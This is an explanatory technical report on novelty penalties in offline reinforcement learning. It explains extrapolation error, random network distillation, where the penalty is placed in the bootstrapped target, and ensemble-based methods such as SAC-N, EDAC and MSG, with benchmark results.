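# Novelty prediction error as a penalty in offline reinforcement learning

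## Learning from a fixed dataset, and how novelty is measured

Offline reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recordings, such as a hospital's treatment histories or a robot's old logs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behavior after observing the outcome of each action. An offline program does not act until training has ended, which is useful where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained program treat patients and would not allow a partly trained one to do so.

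A program that does better than the recorded behaviour must sometimes act differently, and the recordings do not show what happens when it does. Much of the research in the field looks for ways to keep these departures small, or at least well founded. One approach subtracts a novelty signal, so that unfamiliar actions count as worse. Researchers originally built this signal for the opposite purpose, to steer game-playing programs towards unfamiliar situations.

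### States, actions and values

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a storeroom, along a hall and up a ramp. At each step the robot is in some state s (its position, tilt and load) and takes an action a (a speed). It then receives a reward r, a number that scores the step, and moves to the next state s′. The record (s, a, r, s′) is called a transition, and the dataset D is a collection of transitions. A policy π is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset is called the behaviour policy. The goal is to learn a policy with the largest possible return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

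The central quantity is the value function Q(s, a): the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It obeys a consistency rule. The value of a step equals its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Learning algorithms turn this rule into a training label:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′), where the policy chooses a′ in state s′

Researchers call y the bootstrapped target. Only r comes from the recorded data, and the rest is the current estimate of Q, so the estimate is trained partly on its own output.

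When actions are continuous, as speeds are, two neural networks usually share the work. The critic estimates Q and the actor represents the policy. A round of training draws a batch of transitions from D, computes y for each of them with the actor's choice of a′, and moves the critic's Q(s, a) closer to y. The actor then proposes actions for a batch of recorded states, and training adjusts it towards actions with a higher Q. In both halves of the round the critic has to evaluate actions that the actor picked, whether or not D contains them. (In practice a slowly updated copy of the critic supplies the Q inside y, which steadies the learning.)

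Algorithms of this kind are "off-policy", meaning that they can learn from data that another policy collected, so in principle they can work offline without any change. Levine and colleagues note that one can fill the algorithm's memory with the dataset, set the number of new interactions to zero and run it. However, the resulting policy often performs very poorly.

### Extrapolation error

Suppose the robot's log contains trips up the ramp at speeds between 0.2 and 0.5 metres per second. Each trip ends the delivery and earns a reward of twice the speed, so the best recorded trip earned 1.0. The log contains no trips at 2 metres per second, a speed at which the robot would tip over and earn −1. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

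The critic fits the recorded speeds well. Reward rises with speed throughout the data, and a neural network may continue the rise, giving the untried speed of 2 metres per second a value of 4. Training moves the actor towards high values, so the actor settles on that speed. The algorithm then processes a recorded transition from the hall to the foot of the ramp, with reward 0. Its label is 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, whereas the best recorded speed would give only 0.9. The label for the step before that, from the storeroom to the hall, becomes 3.24 instead of 0.81. An error about an action that is missing from the data has corrupted the values of actions that are in it. In longer tasks the error can grow, because a single network holds all the estimates. Raising the value of the hall tends to raise that of the ramp too, which makes the next label higher.

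Only a transition that records the fast climb could bring the 4 back down, and D has none. Online, the robot would try the fast climb, tip over and store the result. The critic's estimate would then fall, and the actor would return to a sensible speed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) calls online learning self-correcting for this reason. An overestimate can even help online, since it leads to an informative trial.

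*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term extrapolation error for a learned value function's error on state-action pairs missing from the data. The actions in such pairs are called out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that the dataset rarely or never contains them for the given state. The critic might as easily underestimate the value of an untried action as overestimate it. Underestimates matter little because the actor avoids those actions, but its search for the highest value favors actions whose values are overestimated.

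Fujimoto and colleagues also list two lesser causes of the error. If the environment is random, a small sample of next states gives a biased estimate of the transition probabilities. Training weights each state-action pair by its frequency in the dataset, which may differ greatly from its frequency under the new policy. Reweighting the data cannot fix the main cause of the error, because pairs missing from the dataset cannot be reweighted.

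They tested the diagnosis on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by training agents with an actor-critic algorithm called DDPG without letting them interact with the environment. In the first test, the agent learned from everything that another DDPG agent had recorded over a million training steps, with noise deliberately added to its actions. In the second, two agents trained side by side on the same data, but only one of them chose the actions, and the passive agent did much worse in every trial. In the third, the agent learned from a million transitions recorded by a trained expert. It soon moved to non-expert actions, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn. Similar failures occur with discrete actions. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained existing algorithms on Atari recordings from a single behaviour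 policy, and the algorithms performed worse than that policy.

### The D4RL datasets and the normalised score

Most of the evidence on novelty penalties comes from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for offline learning. Each task pairs a fixed dataset for training with a simulator for the final test. The simulator is a compromise. A new policy takes actions that the dataset lacks, so estimating its performance from the dataset is unreliable, and running every candidate on a real system is hard to standardise.

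The locomotion tasks involve three simulated robots: halfcheetah (a two-legged runner), hopper and walker2d (a two-legged walker). Each robot comes with several datasets, which differ in the behaviour policy, and most of them hold a million transitions. Fu and colleagues normalise the results as

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. In Hopper, for example, the random return is about −20 and the expert return 3,234, so a policy with a return of 923 scores 29. Scores above 100 are possible. All datasets for one robot use the same two reference returns, as Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out, which makes a score on random data directly comparable with one on expert data.

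The expert whose score defines 100 is an agent trained online with soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic algorithm that also rewards randomness in the policy and takes the lower of two critics' estimates. SAC's score without interaction is therefore a fair measure of how much performance is lost by training on a fixed dataset. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, ran unmodified SAC on 18 locomotion datasets. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use these scores, which average 16.2, as their baseline. The table below gives the mean over the three robots for each type of dataset, calculated from the scores of An and colleagues. The last column shows plain imitation, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions and ignores the rewards.

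| Dataset | What it contains | SAC | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | runs of a randomly initialised policy | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| medium | runs of a SAC agent stopped early, at about a third of expert performance | 18.6 | 56.1 |
| medium-replay | everything an agent recorded in training up to the medium level | 2.6 | 24.8 |
| medium-expert | a mixture of medium and expert runs | 10.3 | 62.7 |
| expert | runs of a fully trained agent | 0.2 | 102.7 |
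| full-replay | everything an agent recorded in training up to the expert level | 51.9 | 50.5 |

On expert data SAC scores −0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 for the three robots, which is no better than random movement and worse than its result on random data. Good data does not prevent extrapolation error and can make it worse, plausibly because an expert does nearly the same thing each time it meets a given state, so almost every other action is OOD. The full-replay data, on which SAC does best, include the early mistakes of the agent that recorded them, so they contain some evidence of what bad actions lead to.

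Individual scores are noisy. On halfcheetah-medium, An and colleagues report 55.2 with a standard deviation of 27.8 over four runs, while Fu and colleagues measured −4.3 on an earlier release of the data. The failure on expert data is much more consistent, with standard deviations between 0.0 and 1.8.

Imitation is a remedy on expert data, but it averages only 49.9 over all 18 datasets because it learns a mediocre policy when the data come from one. Imitation also suffers from distribution shift. Levine and colleagues cite a result for a learner that has the correct action for every recorded state but still errs at a rate ε on states like those in the data. Over H steps, the best possible bound on its mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead it to states that the data do not cover. The bound falls to Hε if the learner can collect new data along its own path.

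D4RL also contains AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. It has six datasets of a million transitions each, covering three maze sizes. Many recordings lead to places other than the test goal, so a successful policy has to combine parts of different recordings. A score of 70 means that the robot reaches the goal in about 70 of 100 attempts. Unmodified SAC scores 0.0 on all six datasets. These zeros are weaker evidence about extrapolation error than the locomotion results, because the reward is so sparse that SAC also scored zero when Fu and colleagues let it interact with the maze.

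### Measuring novelty

The critic's estimate for the fast climb would do less harm if the agent also had a measure of how unfamiliar that action is. Research on exploration had already produced such measures. Because rewards are rare in many tasks, researchers add a bonus to the reward that is large in new situations and shrinks with repetition. The simplest bonus is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has encountered the state-action pair (s, a). Counting works poorly in large or continuous spaces, where an agent almost never visits the same state twice.

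Prediction error can stand in for the count. A network predicts something about each situation, trains on the agent's experience and does worse on inputs unlike those it has trained on. An early choice was to predict the next observation, but that rewards pure noise: a television showing static is unpredictable however long the agent watches it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided this with a prediction task that has a fixed answer for every input. They take a neural network with random weights and never train it. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce its outputs on the data the agent has collected. The remaining error is the novelty score:

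b(x) = ‖f(x) − f̄(x)‖²

Here f is the predictor, f̄ is the random target (the frozen network), and the double bars denote the length of the difference between their output vectors. The outputs of f̄ have no meaning and don't need any, because f̄ serves as a function that the predictor can match only where it has had examples. The score is thus meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

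Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, training the predictor on zeros mixed with a second digit. They varied the proportions but kept the total number of images constant. The error on unseen images of the second digit fell as its share of the training set grew. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are scarce, an agent trained only on this bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms. Random network distillation (RND) has since become a common component of reinforcement learning systems. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests it both for exploration and for caution in offline learning.

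For exploration, Burda and colleagues gave the networks only the observation. Offline, that input would make the score useless for choosing between actions, because the state s′ in the bootstrapped target and the states on which the actor trains all come from recorded transitions and are therefore familiar. In the delivery example, the foot of the ramp may occur a thousand times in the log, so a score for the state alone would be close to zero whether the robot climbs at 0.4 metres per second or at 2. Because the novelty is in the combination of state and action, Nikulin and colleagues give both networks the pair x = (s, a), and Rezaeifar and colleagues define the bonus on the same pair. The way a network combines the two inputs, called its conditioning, is a design choice that strongly affects training.

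Names and symbols differ between papers. Nikulin and colleagues call the random target the prior. Jeong and colleagues write the two networks as f_t and f_p and divide the squared error by the number of outputs, which changes only its scale. Burda and colleagues say "target network", but elsewhere in reinforcement learning that means the slowly updated copy of the critic, so this report uses "random target". Papers on offline learning usually call b(s, a) an anti-exploration bonus, although it works as a novelty penalty. They multiply it by a penalty weight λ, often written α or β, which sets how cautious the policy is.

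## Where to subtract the penalty

To discourage unfamiliar actions, Rezaeifar and colleagues subtract a novelty penalty from the value of the next action. Their abstract describes subtracting it from the reward, where exploration methods add a novelty bonus, but in the body of the paper they argue that this would do almost nothing offline. Nikulin and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues later adopted the same placement.

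With the penalty in the reward, the training label becomes

y = r − λb(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′)

The pair (s, a) always comes from the dataset that the novelty predictor trained on, so b(s, a) is close to zero. The actor chooses a′, which may be unfamiliar, but the formula doesn't penalize it. Rare recorded pairs keep some prediction error, so a reward penalty would mildly discourage rare actions. But extrapolation error comes from pairs missing from the dataset, which have no recorded reward to subtract a penalty from.

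In online learning, it makes sense to add the bonus to the reward, because the agent has just chosen the action and may never have tried it before. Jeong and colleagues use the same signal in both settings, adding λb(s) to the reward for exploration and subtracting λb(s′, a′) from the next value for offline learning.

### Penalising the bootstrapped value

The offline label is then

y = r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − λb(s′, a′)]

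For example, suppose a recorded transition has reward r = 1 and discount γ = 0.9, and two actions are possible in the next state s′. The dataset contains one of them, which has value 10 and novelty b = 0. The other is missing from the dataset, and the critic extrapolates a value of 14 for it. The algorithm computes the label from the action with the higher value after any penalty.

| Penalty | Seen action | Unseen action | Label |
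|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 14 | 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6 |
| in the reward, where b(s, a) = 0 | 10 | 14 | 1 − 0 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6 |
| in the bootstrapped value, λb = 3 | 10 | 14 − 3 = 11 | 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9 |
| in the bootstrapped value, λb = 6 | 10 | 14 − 6 = 8 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |

The unseen action's penalized estimate falls below the other action's once λb exceeds 4, the gap between the two original estimates. A smaller penalty still reduces the error in the label. At λb = 3 the unseen action keeps the higher estimate, but the label is only 0.9 above the value that the data support, compared with 3.6 without a penalty. The critic's estimate for the unseen action stays at 14 in every row, because no recorded transition trains it. The penalty takes effect only when the algorithm uses that estimate.

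The table assumes that the penalised values also decide which action the algorithm picks. With continuous actions the actor does the picking, so the penalty has to enter its objective too. For each recorded state s, training adjusts the actor to increase

Q(s, π(s)) − λb(s, π(s))

If λb = 6 appeared only in the critic's label, the actor would still prefer the unseen action, whose unpenalised value is 14, and the label would be 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. That is too low for a state in which a recorded action is worth 10. The finished policy would also take the unseen action in deployment, where only the actor chooses. If λb = 6 appeared only in the actor's objective, the actor would pick the seen action and the label would be 10, as in the last row. The critic's penalty is still useful because the actor does not always take its preferred action. In the algorithm of Rezaeifar and colleagues, for instance,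 the next action includes random noise.

The actor and critic penalties can therefore have different weights. Rezaeifar and colleagues tried five values for each. The best pair on the locomotion tasks was 5 for the actor and 1 for the critic, and on tasks with a simulated hand it was 10 for both. Nikulin and colleagues use a single weight for locomotion but separate ones for the AntMaze navigation tasks, where the actor's weight is between 10 and 500 times the critic's.

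Nikulin and colleagues report this need without explaining it. A plausible reason is that penalties accumulate in the critic, because each label passes its penalty back to earlier states, whereas the actor's penalty applies only once, to the current action. On AntMaze they use a discount of 0.999 and scale the goal's reward to 100. From 500 steps away the goal is worth about 61, and a penalty of 0.16 on every step would add up to about 63. The critic's penalties could then make reaching the goal look worse than doing nothing.

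The published formulas also differ in whether γ multiplies the penalty. Rezaeifar and colleagues put the penalty inside the bracket that γ multiplies in their argument, as above, but subtract it outside the bracket in the critic loss they train with. For λb = 3, the label in the example would then be 1 + 12.6 − 3 = 10.6 instead of 10.9. Nikulin and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues put the penalty inside. The difference matters little, because an undiscounted penalty with weight λ equals a discounted one with weight λ/γ, which is one per cent larger at the common discount of 0.99.

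### Why the placements agree in exact dynamic programming

The failure of the reward penalty is a consequence of having limited data. Rezaeifar and colleagues prove that the two placements lead to the same policies in exact dynamic programming, which computes the value of every state-action pair in repeated sweeps, with full knowledge of the rewards and of how the environment responds. Each sweep first picks the best action in every state and then updates all the values. With the penalty in the reward, sweep k + 1 computes

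πₖ₊₁(s) = the action a with the largest Qₖ(s, a)

Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = r(s, a) − λb(s, a) + γ E[Qₖ(s′, πₖ₊₁(s′))]

where E denotes the average over possible next states. Now define a second value function that leaves out the penalty for the current action:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + λb(s, a)

Since Q = Q⁺ − λb, the first line becomes a choice of the action with the largest Q⁺ₖ(s, a) − λb(s, a). Adding λb(s, a) to both sides of the second line removes the penalty from the reward, and replacing Qₖ on the right brings it back in the next value:

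Q⁺ₖ₊₁(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q⁺ₖ(s′, πₖ₊₁(s′)) − λb(s′, πₖ₊₁(s′))]

This is the second placement. If the starting values satisfy Q⁺₀ = Q₀ + λb, the two procedures choose the same action in every state at every sweep. With other starting values, both still converge to the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of r − λb. Their values differ only by the penalty for the current action.

In the example, a full sweep would visit the unseen action in s′ and subtract the penalty (λb = 6) from its reward, which would lower the action's value from 14 to 8. The seen action would then have the highest value, 10, so the label for the preceding transition would be 10. Under the second placement, the unseen action's value would remain 14, but the algorithm would subtract the 6 when reading it, and the label would again be 10.

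In offline training, the update that would lower the value from 14 to 8 never happens, because it needs a transition that starts with the unseen action. The penalty must therefore be subtracted when another transition's label uses that action's value. Rezaeifar and colleagues state that their equivalence does not hold in the approximate offline setting. They base their case against the reward penalty on this reasoning and report no experiment comparing the two placements.

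### The link to staying near the behaviour policy

Many offline methods take a more direct route to caution and penalise a policy for diverging from the behaviour policy. A common measure of the divergence between a policy π and a reference policy μ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖μ) = Σₐ π(a|s) ln [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)]

It is zero when the two policies agree and large when π often takes actions that μ rarely takes. Rezaeifar and colleagues show that the novelty penalty is a limiting case of a KL penalty. The reference policy in their derivation is a softmax of −b, a formula that turns scores into probabilities:

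π_b(a|s) = exp(−λb(s, a)/τ) / Σ_c exp(−λb(s, c)/τ)

Here c runs over all the actions available in s. More familiar actions receive higher probabilities. The temperature τ > 0 controls how sharply the probabilities differ.

Let the policy maximise its expected value minus τ times the divergence from π_b. Splitting the logarithm in the KL formula gives

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − τ KL(π‖π_b) = Σₐ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) + τ ln π_b(a|s)] + τH(π)

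where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness. Inserting the definition of π_b turns the square bracket into Q(s, a) − Δ(s, a), with

Δ(s, a) = λb(s, a) + τ ln Σ_c exp(−λb(s, c)/τ)

Now let τ shrink to zero. With a finite number of actions the entropy is bounded, so the term τH(π) vanishes. The action with the smallest b dominates the sum inside the logarithm, and the second term of Δ tends to −λ min_c b(s, c). In the limit,

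Δ(s, a) = λ [b(s, a) − min_c b(s, c)]

If some action in each state has b = 0, the minimum is zero and Δ equals the novelty penalty λb(s, a). The same substitution in the value update gives the bootstrapped target with the penalty inside the bracket.

The penalty remains as the divergence's weight τ goes to zero, because the reference policy π_b becomes more extreme and the two effects cancel. Suppose λb = 6 for the unseen action. At τ = 1, π_b takes that action with a probability of 0.25 per cent, and a policy that always takes it incurs a penalty of 6.002. At τ = 0.1 the divergence counts for a tenth as much, but the probability has dropped to about e⁻⁶⁰, so the penalty is still 6. Lowering τ does make the best policy less random. If the unseen action has a value of 14 and the other action a value of 10, the best policy takes the unseen action about 12 per cent of the time at τ = 1 and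 practically never at τ = 0.1.

Rezaeifar and colleagues justify the assumption that each state has an action with b = 0 by noting that every state in the dataset comes with a recorded action, on which a well-trained predictor makes no error. Real predictors leave some error. If the least novel action in a state has λb = 0.5, its novelty penalty is 0.5, whereas its limiting KL penalty would be zero. The ranking of actions within the state is the same, but the novelty penalty makes the label for the preceding transition lower by γ × 0.5. It therefore also reduces the value of states in which every action is somewhat unfamiliar. This can happen in the final state of a recording that stopped at a time limit, because the log contains no action for that state.

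The reference policy π_b also differs from the behaviour policy in a way that affects performance. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains 900 climbs at 0.2 metres per second and 100 at 0.5. A KL penalty towards the behaviour policy would be 2.3τ for always climbing at the faster speed and only 0.1τ for always climbing at the slower one, because the slower climb is more common. If the predictor has learned both speeds well, b is near zero for each, and the rewards determine the choice. The difference between the two penalties is smaller in practice, since prediction error also falls as examples accumulate, so the novelty penalty still slightly favours common actions.

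### Rewards from a predictor trained on other data

The objection to a reward penalty applies only when the predictor and the critic learn from the same transitions. It does not apply when a learned model of the environment generates extra transitions, which can contain unfamiliar state-action pairs. Nor does it apply when the predictor trains on only a selected part of the data, because b then varies widely over the rest.

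In *Random Expert Distillation*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019) used such a predictor for imitation learning. They trained it only on an expert's state-action pairs and defined the reward as exp(−σ × error), where σ sets the scale. The reward is near 1 for behaviour like the expert's and near 0 for anything else. Their learner could act in the simulator for up to five million steps, so it tried non-expert actions itself and received low rewards for them.

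With four expert recordings per robot, the method matched or beat two established alternatives on four of five simulated robots. On the fifth, HalfCheetah, it reached a return of 3,072, compared with 4,516 for the best alternative. On HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant, the method also had to start from a policy pretrained by plain imitation, whereas the alternatives could start from a random one. Wang and colleagues suspect that a fixed reward gives the learner less incentive to explore. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that the method also performs worse when expert data are sparse.

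*From Novelty to Imitation* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2025) applies the idea to fully offline learning with a method called ReLOAD. It starts with a dataset without rewards and one expert recording. The predictor learns to match the random target on the expert's pairs of successive states (s, s′), so the recording need not include the expert's actions. The trained predictor then scores every transition in the dataset, and the negative of its error becomes the reward. This is equivalent to subtracting a novelty penalty from a reward of zero. Subtracting the penalty from the reward fails when the predictor is trained on the whole dataset, but ReLOAD trains it only on the expert's pairs.

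For stability, Chaudhary and Behera convert the error into a reward of 10 × exp(−5 × error) on the locomotion tasks. A transition with no error receives 10, one with an error of 0.1 receives 6.1, and one with an error of 0.5 receives 0.8. They then train a policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that avoids evaluating actions outside the dataset. The new rewards only rank recorded transitions, so IQL has to handle extrapolation error.

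The table below gives total normalised scores, averaged over ten random seeds. Adroit is a set of tasks with a simulated hand. AILOT is a rival method that derives rewards by aligning recordings with the expert's in a learned space.

| Tasks | IQL with the true rewards | AILOT | ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| locomotion (9 datasets) | 692.4 | 732.8 | 733.2 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 391.3 | 427.9 | 424.7 |
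| Adroit (8 datasets) | 118.1 | 162.2 | 165.9 |

ReLOAD scores higher than training on the true rewards in all three groups and is about level with AILOT. Its reward labelling takes less than a minute, while AILOT's takes about ten minutes. Using five expert recordings instead of one raises the locomotion total only to 737.2. About two thirds of ReLOAD's margin over the true rewards on locomotion comes from the three hopper datasets. On Adroit, 44 of the 48 points come from the two pen-spinning datasets, where one of ReLOAD's scores has a standard deviation of 24.6.

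The Adroit result is also hard to explain by similarity to the expert. Chaudhary and Behera list only ten training iterations for the predictor on those tasks, compared with a hundred elsewhere. If each iteration is a single update, as their pseudocode suggests, the predictor can hardly have fitted the expert recording.

The comparison also depends partly on rewards, because Chaudhary and Behera choose the trajectory with the highest true reward in the dataset as the expert recording and then discard the rewards. Someone applying the method to unlabelled logs would need another way to recognise a good recording.

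They also offer a theorem that the average error over the whole dataset exceeds the average over expert transitions. They assume that some group of non-expert transitions has an above-expert average error, and infer that non-expert transitions as a whole do too, because the remaining errors cannot be negative. This does not follow. If expert transitions have an average error of 0.1, a tenth of the non-expert ones have 0.5 and the rest have 0.01, the non-expert average is 0.059, which is below the expert average. The theorem would hold if they assumed a higher average error for non-expert transitions as a whole, but that nearly assumes the conclusion. Even then, it would only concern averages, and a useful reward has to rank individual transitions correctly.

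## Disagreement among an ensemble as the penalty

A group of critics trained on the same dataset can also supply a novelty penalty, as an alternative to random network distillation. If the critics start from different random weights, training brings their estimates together on recorded state-action pairs, but each critic extrapolates differently elsewhere. The spread of the estimates, called ensemble disagreement, is therefore small for familiar actions and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones.

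Disagreement is formally related to the RND error, but it depends on values as well as familiarity. RND gives an unfamiliar action a high score whatever its consequences. The critics' estimates for such an action may still be close, for instance because speed makes little difference in that state, and then the disagreement penalty is small. An and colleagues see this as the main advantage, since a policy should be free to take unseen actions whose values the critics can predict with confidence. Disagreement also has the same units as the values it corrects, whereas the scale of the RND error depends on an arbitrary random target.

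### The minimum of N critics

An and colleagues extended SAC's minimum over two critics to a minimum over N, and called the result SAC-N. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, every critic trains on the label

y = r + γ minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′)

and training adjusts the actor to increase minⱼ Qⱼ(s, π(s)). The caution thus enters both the bootstrapped target and the actor's objective, and N sets its strength in both.

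Taking the minimum amounts to subtracting a multiple of the spread. Suppose the N estimates for a pair are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The lowest of them is then, on average,

E[minⱼ Qⱼ] = m − c_N σ

where c_N depends only on N. An and colleagues use the approximation

c_N ≈ Φ⁻¹[(N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1)]

in which Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. The table compares it with the exact multiples. It also applies the exact multiples to the two actions from the earlier example, with assumed spreads of 0.2 for the seen action (mean 10) and 3 for the unseen one (mean 14).

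| Critics | Exact c_N | Approximation | Seen action | Unseen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.56 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 9.4 | 4.9 |

The approximation is about 6 per cent too high for two critics and very accurate for ten or more. With two critics the unseen action still looks better, which fits the failure of unmodified SAC. Ten critics are enough to reverse the order. Going from 10 critics to 500 only doubles the multiple of the standard deviation. If the strength of the penalty were all that mattered, one could use ten critics and subtract twice as many standard deviations from their mean.

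Real critics are not independent draws, because they share labels, so An and colleagues measured the effect directly. They trained ten critics on halfcheetah-medium and compared random actions with actions from the behaviour policy. The gap between the mean and the minimum of the critics' estimates was much larger for the random actions throughout training, and it closely followed the standard deviation. Increasing N widened the difference in this gap between the two kinds of action.

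On hopper-medium, SAC-N scores 100.3, while unmodified SAC scores 0.8. An and colleagues compared SAC-N with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which pushes down the values of actions outside the data without measuring how uncertain those values are. On the medium datasets, SAC-N's actions lay at a wider range of distances from the recorded ones than CQL's. Adding critics to CQL did not help, and its score on hopper-medium fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with a hundred.

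### Directions in which critics agree

SAC-N needed 10 critics on halfcheetah and 20 on most walker2d datasets, but 200 or 500 on hopper. To find out why, An and colleagues examined the critics' slopes, which describe how each critic's estimate changes when the action changes slightly.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses a speed and a steering angle, and two critics agree on the value of a recorded action. Both critics' estimates rise by 0.8 per unit of speed, but the first rises by 0.6 per unit of steering, while the second falls by 0.6. A change in steering makes the critics disagree, so the minimum of their estimates falls. An increase in speed raises both estimates equally, so the spread stays at zero and the minimum rises, which draws the actor towards speeds that the data do not contain.

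In general, let gⱼ be the slope of critic j at a recorded action, scaled to length 1, and let V be the variance matrix of these slopes across the ensemble. A step of length k in the direction w gives the estimates a variance of approximately

k² wᵀVw

which is small for any w along which the slopes coincide. An and colleagues prove a bound on the least contested direction. If the two most different slopes have a cosine similarity of 1 − ε, the variance in that direction is at most k²ε(N − 1)/(Nd), where d is the number of action dimensions. Nearly parallel slopes therefore guarantee a weak spot in the penalty.

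Their remedy, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), trains the critics to slope in different directions. On recorded pairs it minimises

Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − y)² + [η/(N − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ gᵢ · gⱼ

where η sets the weight of the diversity term. With η = 0 the method is SAC-N. The second sum is lowest when the average slope is zero, and the total variance of the slopes, 1 minus the squared length of their average, is then at its maximum of 1.

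| Robot | Critics in SAC-N | Critics in EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah | 10 | 10 |
| walker2d | 20 (100 on expert data) | 10 |
| hopper | 200 or 500 | 50 |

The two methods have almost the same average score, so on hopper the diversity term makes 75% to 90% of the critics unnecessary. Its effect depends on the data. With 50 critics on hopper-medium, the score is 7.3 without the term, 102.2 at η = 0.5 and 75.5 at η = 5. On hopper-random, the scores for the same settings are 25.3, 9.3 and 1.9.

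An and colleagues also tried directly rewarding the critics for disagreeing about values. On walker2d-expert, this either sent the values to infinity or pushed them far too low, because it made the critics disagree about recorded actions as well. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation of the critics' values was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, compared with 1.2 and 10.5 for EDAC. EDAC's diversity term changes only the slopes, so the critics can still agree at the recorded action.

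EDAC increases the total variance of the critics' slopes because the variance that matters, in the direction where the critics disagree least, takes a lot of computation to optimise. A large total does not ensure that the slopes spread evenly over all directions, contrary to what An and colleagues argue. For example, two critics that slope in exactly opposite directions along the speed axis have the maximum total variance and no disagreement about steering. The number of critics also sets a limit, because the variance matrix of N slopes covers at most N − 1 directions. For the pen-spinning tasks, EDAC uses 20 critics to control a hand with 24 degrees of freedom, so for small steps there are at least five directions in which the critics agree. EDAC still scores 52.1 on the pen data from human demonstrations, compared with 9.5 for SAC-N with 100 critics, so diversity helps even where it cannot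 cover every direction.

### A separate target for each critic

SAC-N and EDAC give all their critics the same pessimistic label. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that a shared label can turn the penalty into a bonus because critics extrapolate. If a critic fits a straight line through the rewards for recorded speeds, lowering the label of the slowest climb makes the line steeper, which raises the value it extrapolates for a climb at 2 metres per second.

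Their proof concerns infinitely wide networks, for which the estimate for any pair is a weighted sum of the recorded pairs' labels, and some of the weights can be negative. Suppose that the critics' estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for pair A and 4 for pair B, that γ = 0.9, and that a label computed from B enters the estimate for A with weight −0.5. Subtracting B's standard deviation lowers the label by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and so raises the estimate for A by 1.8. Subtracting A's own standard deviation lowers that estimate by only 1, so the penalized estimate for A ends up 0.8 higher than it would be with no penalty.

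The alternative is to give each critic a label from its own estimate:

yᵢ = r + γ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

Each critic's errors then pass through its whole chain of labels, and the algorithm measures the spread only at the end. If the errors for A and B are independent in the example, the spread for A becomes √(1² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.1. A standard deviation cannot be negative, whatever the weights, so the penalty cannot become a bonus. Ghasemipour and colleagues use this rule in their method, Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG). The actor maximises the mean of the critics' estimates minus λ standard deviations, and λ is 4 or 8 in most of their experiments. Both exceed the multiple of 3.04 that SAC-N obtains from 500 critics.

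To check that the sign reversal does not depend on infinite width, they simulated small random problems with linear critics 1,000 times. After they excluded the cases in which learning would diverge, 221 runs gave at least one pair a bonus instead of a penalty. These problems are artificial, so the count shows that the reversal is easy to produce but is weak evidence of how often it occurs on real data.

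On the AntMaze benchmark, shared labels failed completely with both 4 and 64 critics, whether the shared label used the minimum or the mean minus one standard deviation. The code for the three versions differs by two lines. The table gives the scores on the two largest mazes and includes IQL, the strongest earlier method.

| Dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-large-play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
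| antmaze-large-diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Ghasemipour and colleagues report the best setting they found for each dataset, which favours a method with several settings to tune. On the locomotion tasks, the shared minimum matched MSG with 4 critics, but with 64 it became much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. This seems to conflict with An and colleagues' good hopper results, which used a shared minimum over hundreds of critics. The proof does not resolve this because it covers the mean minus a standard deviation, not the minimum.

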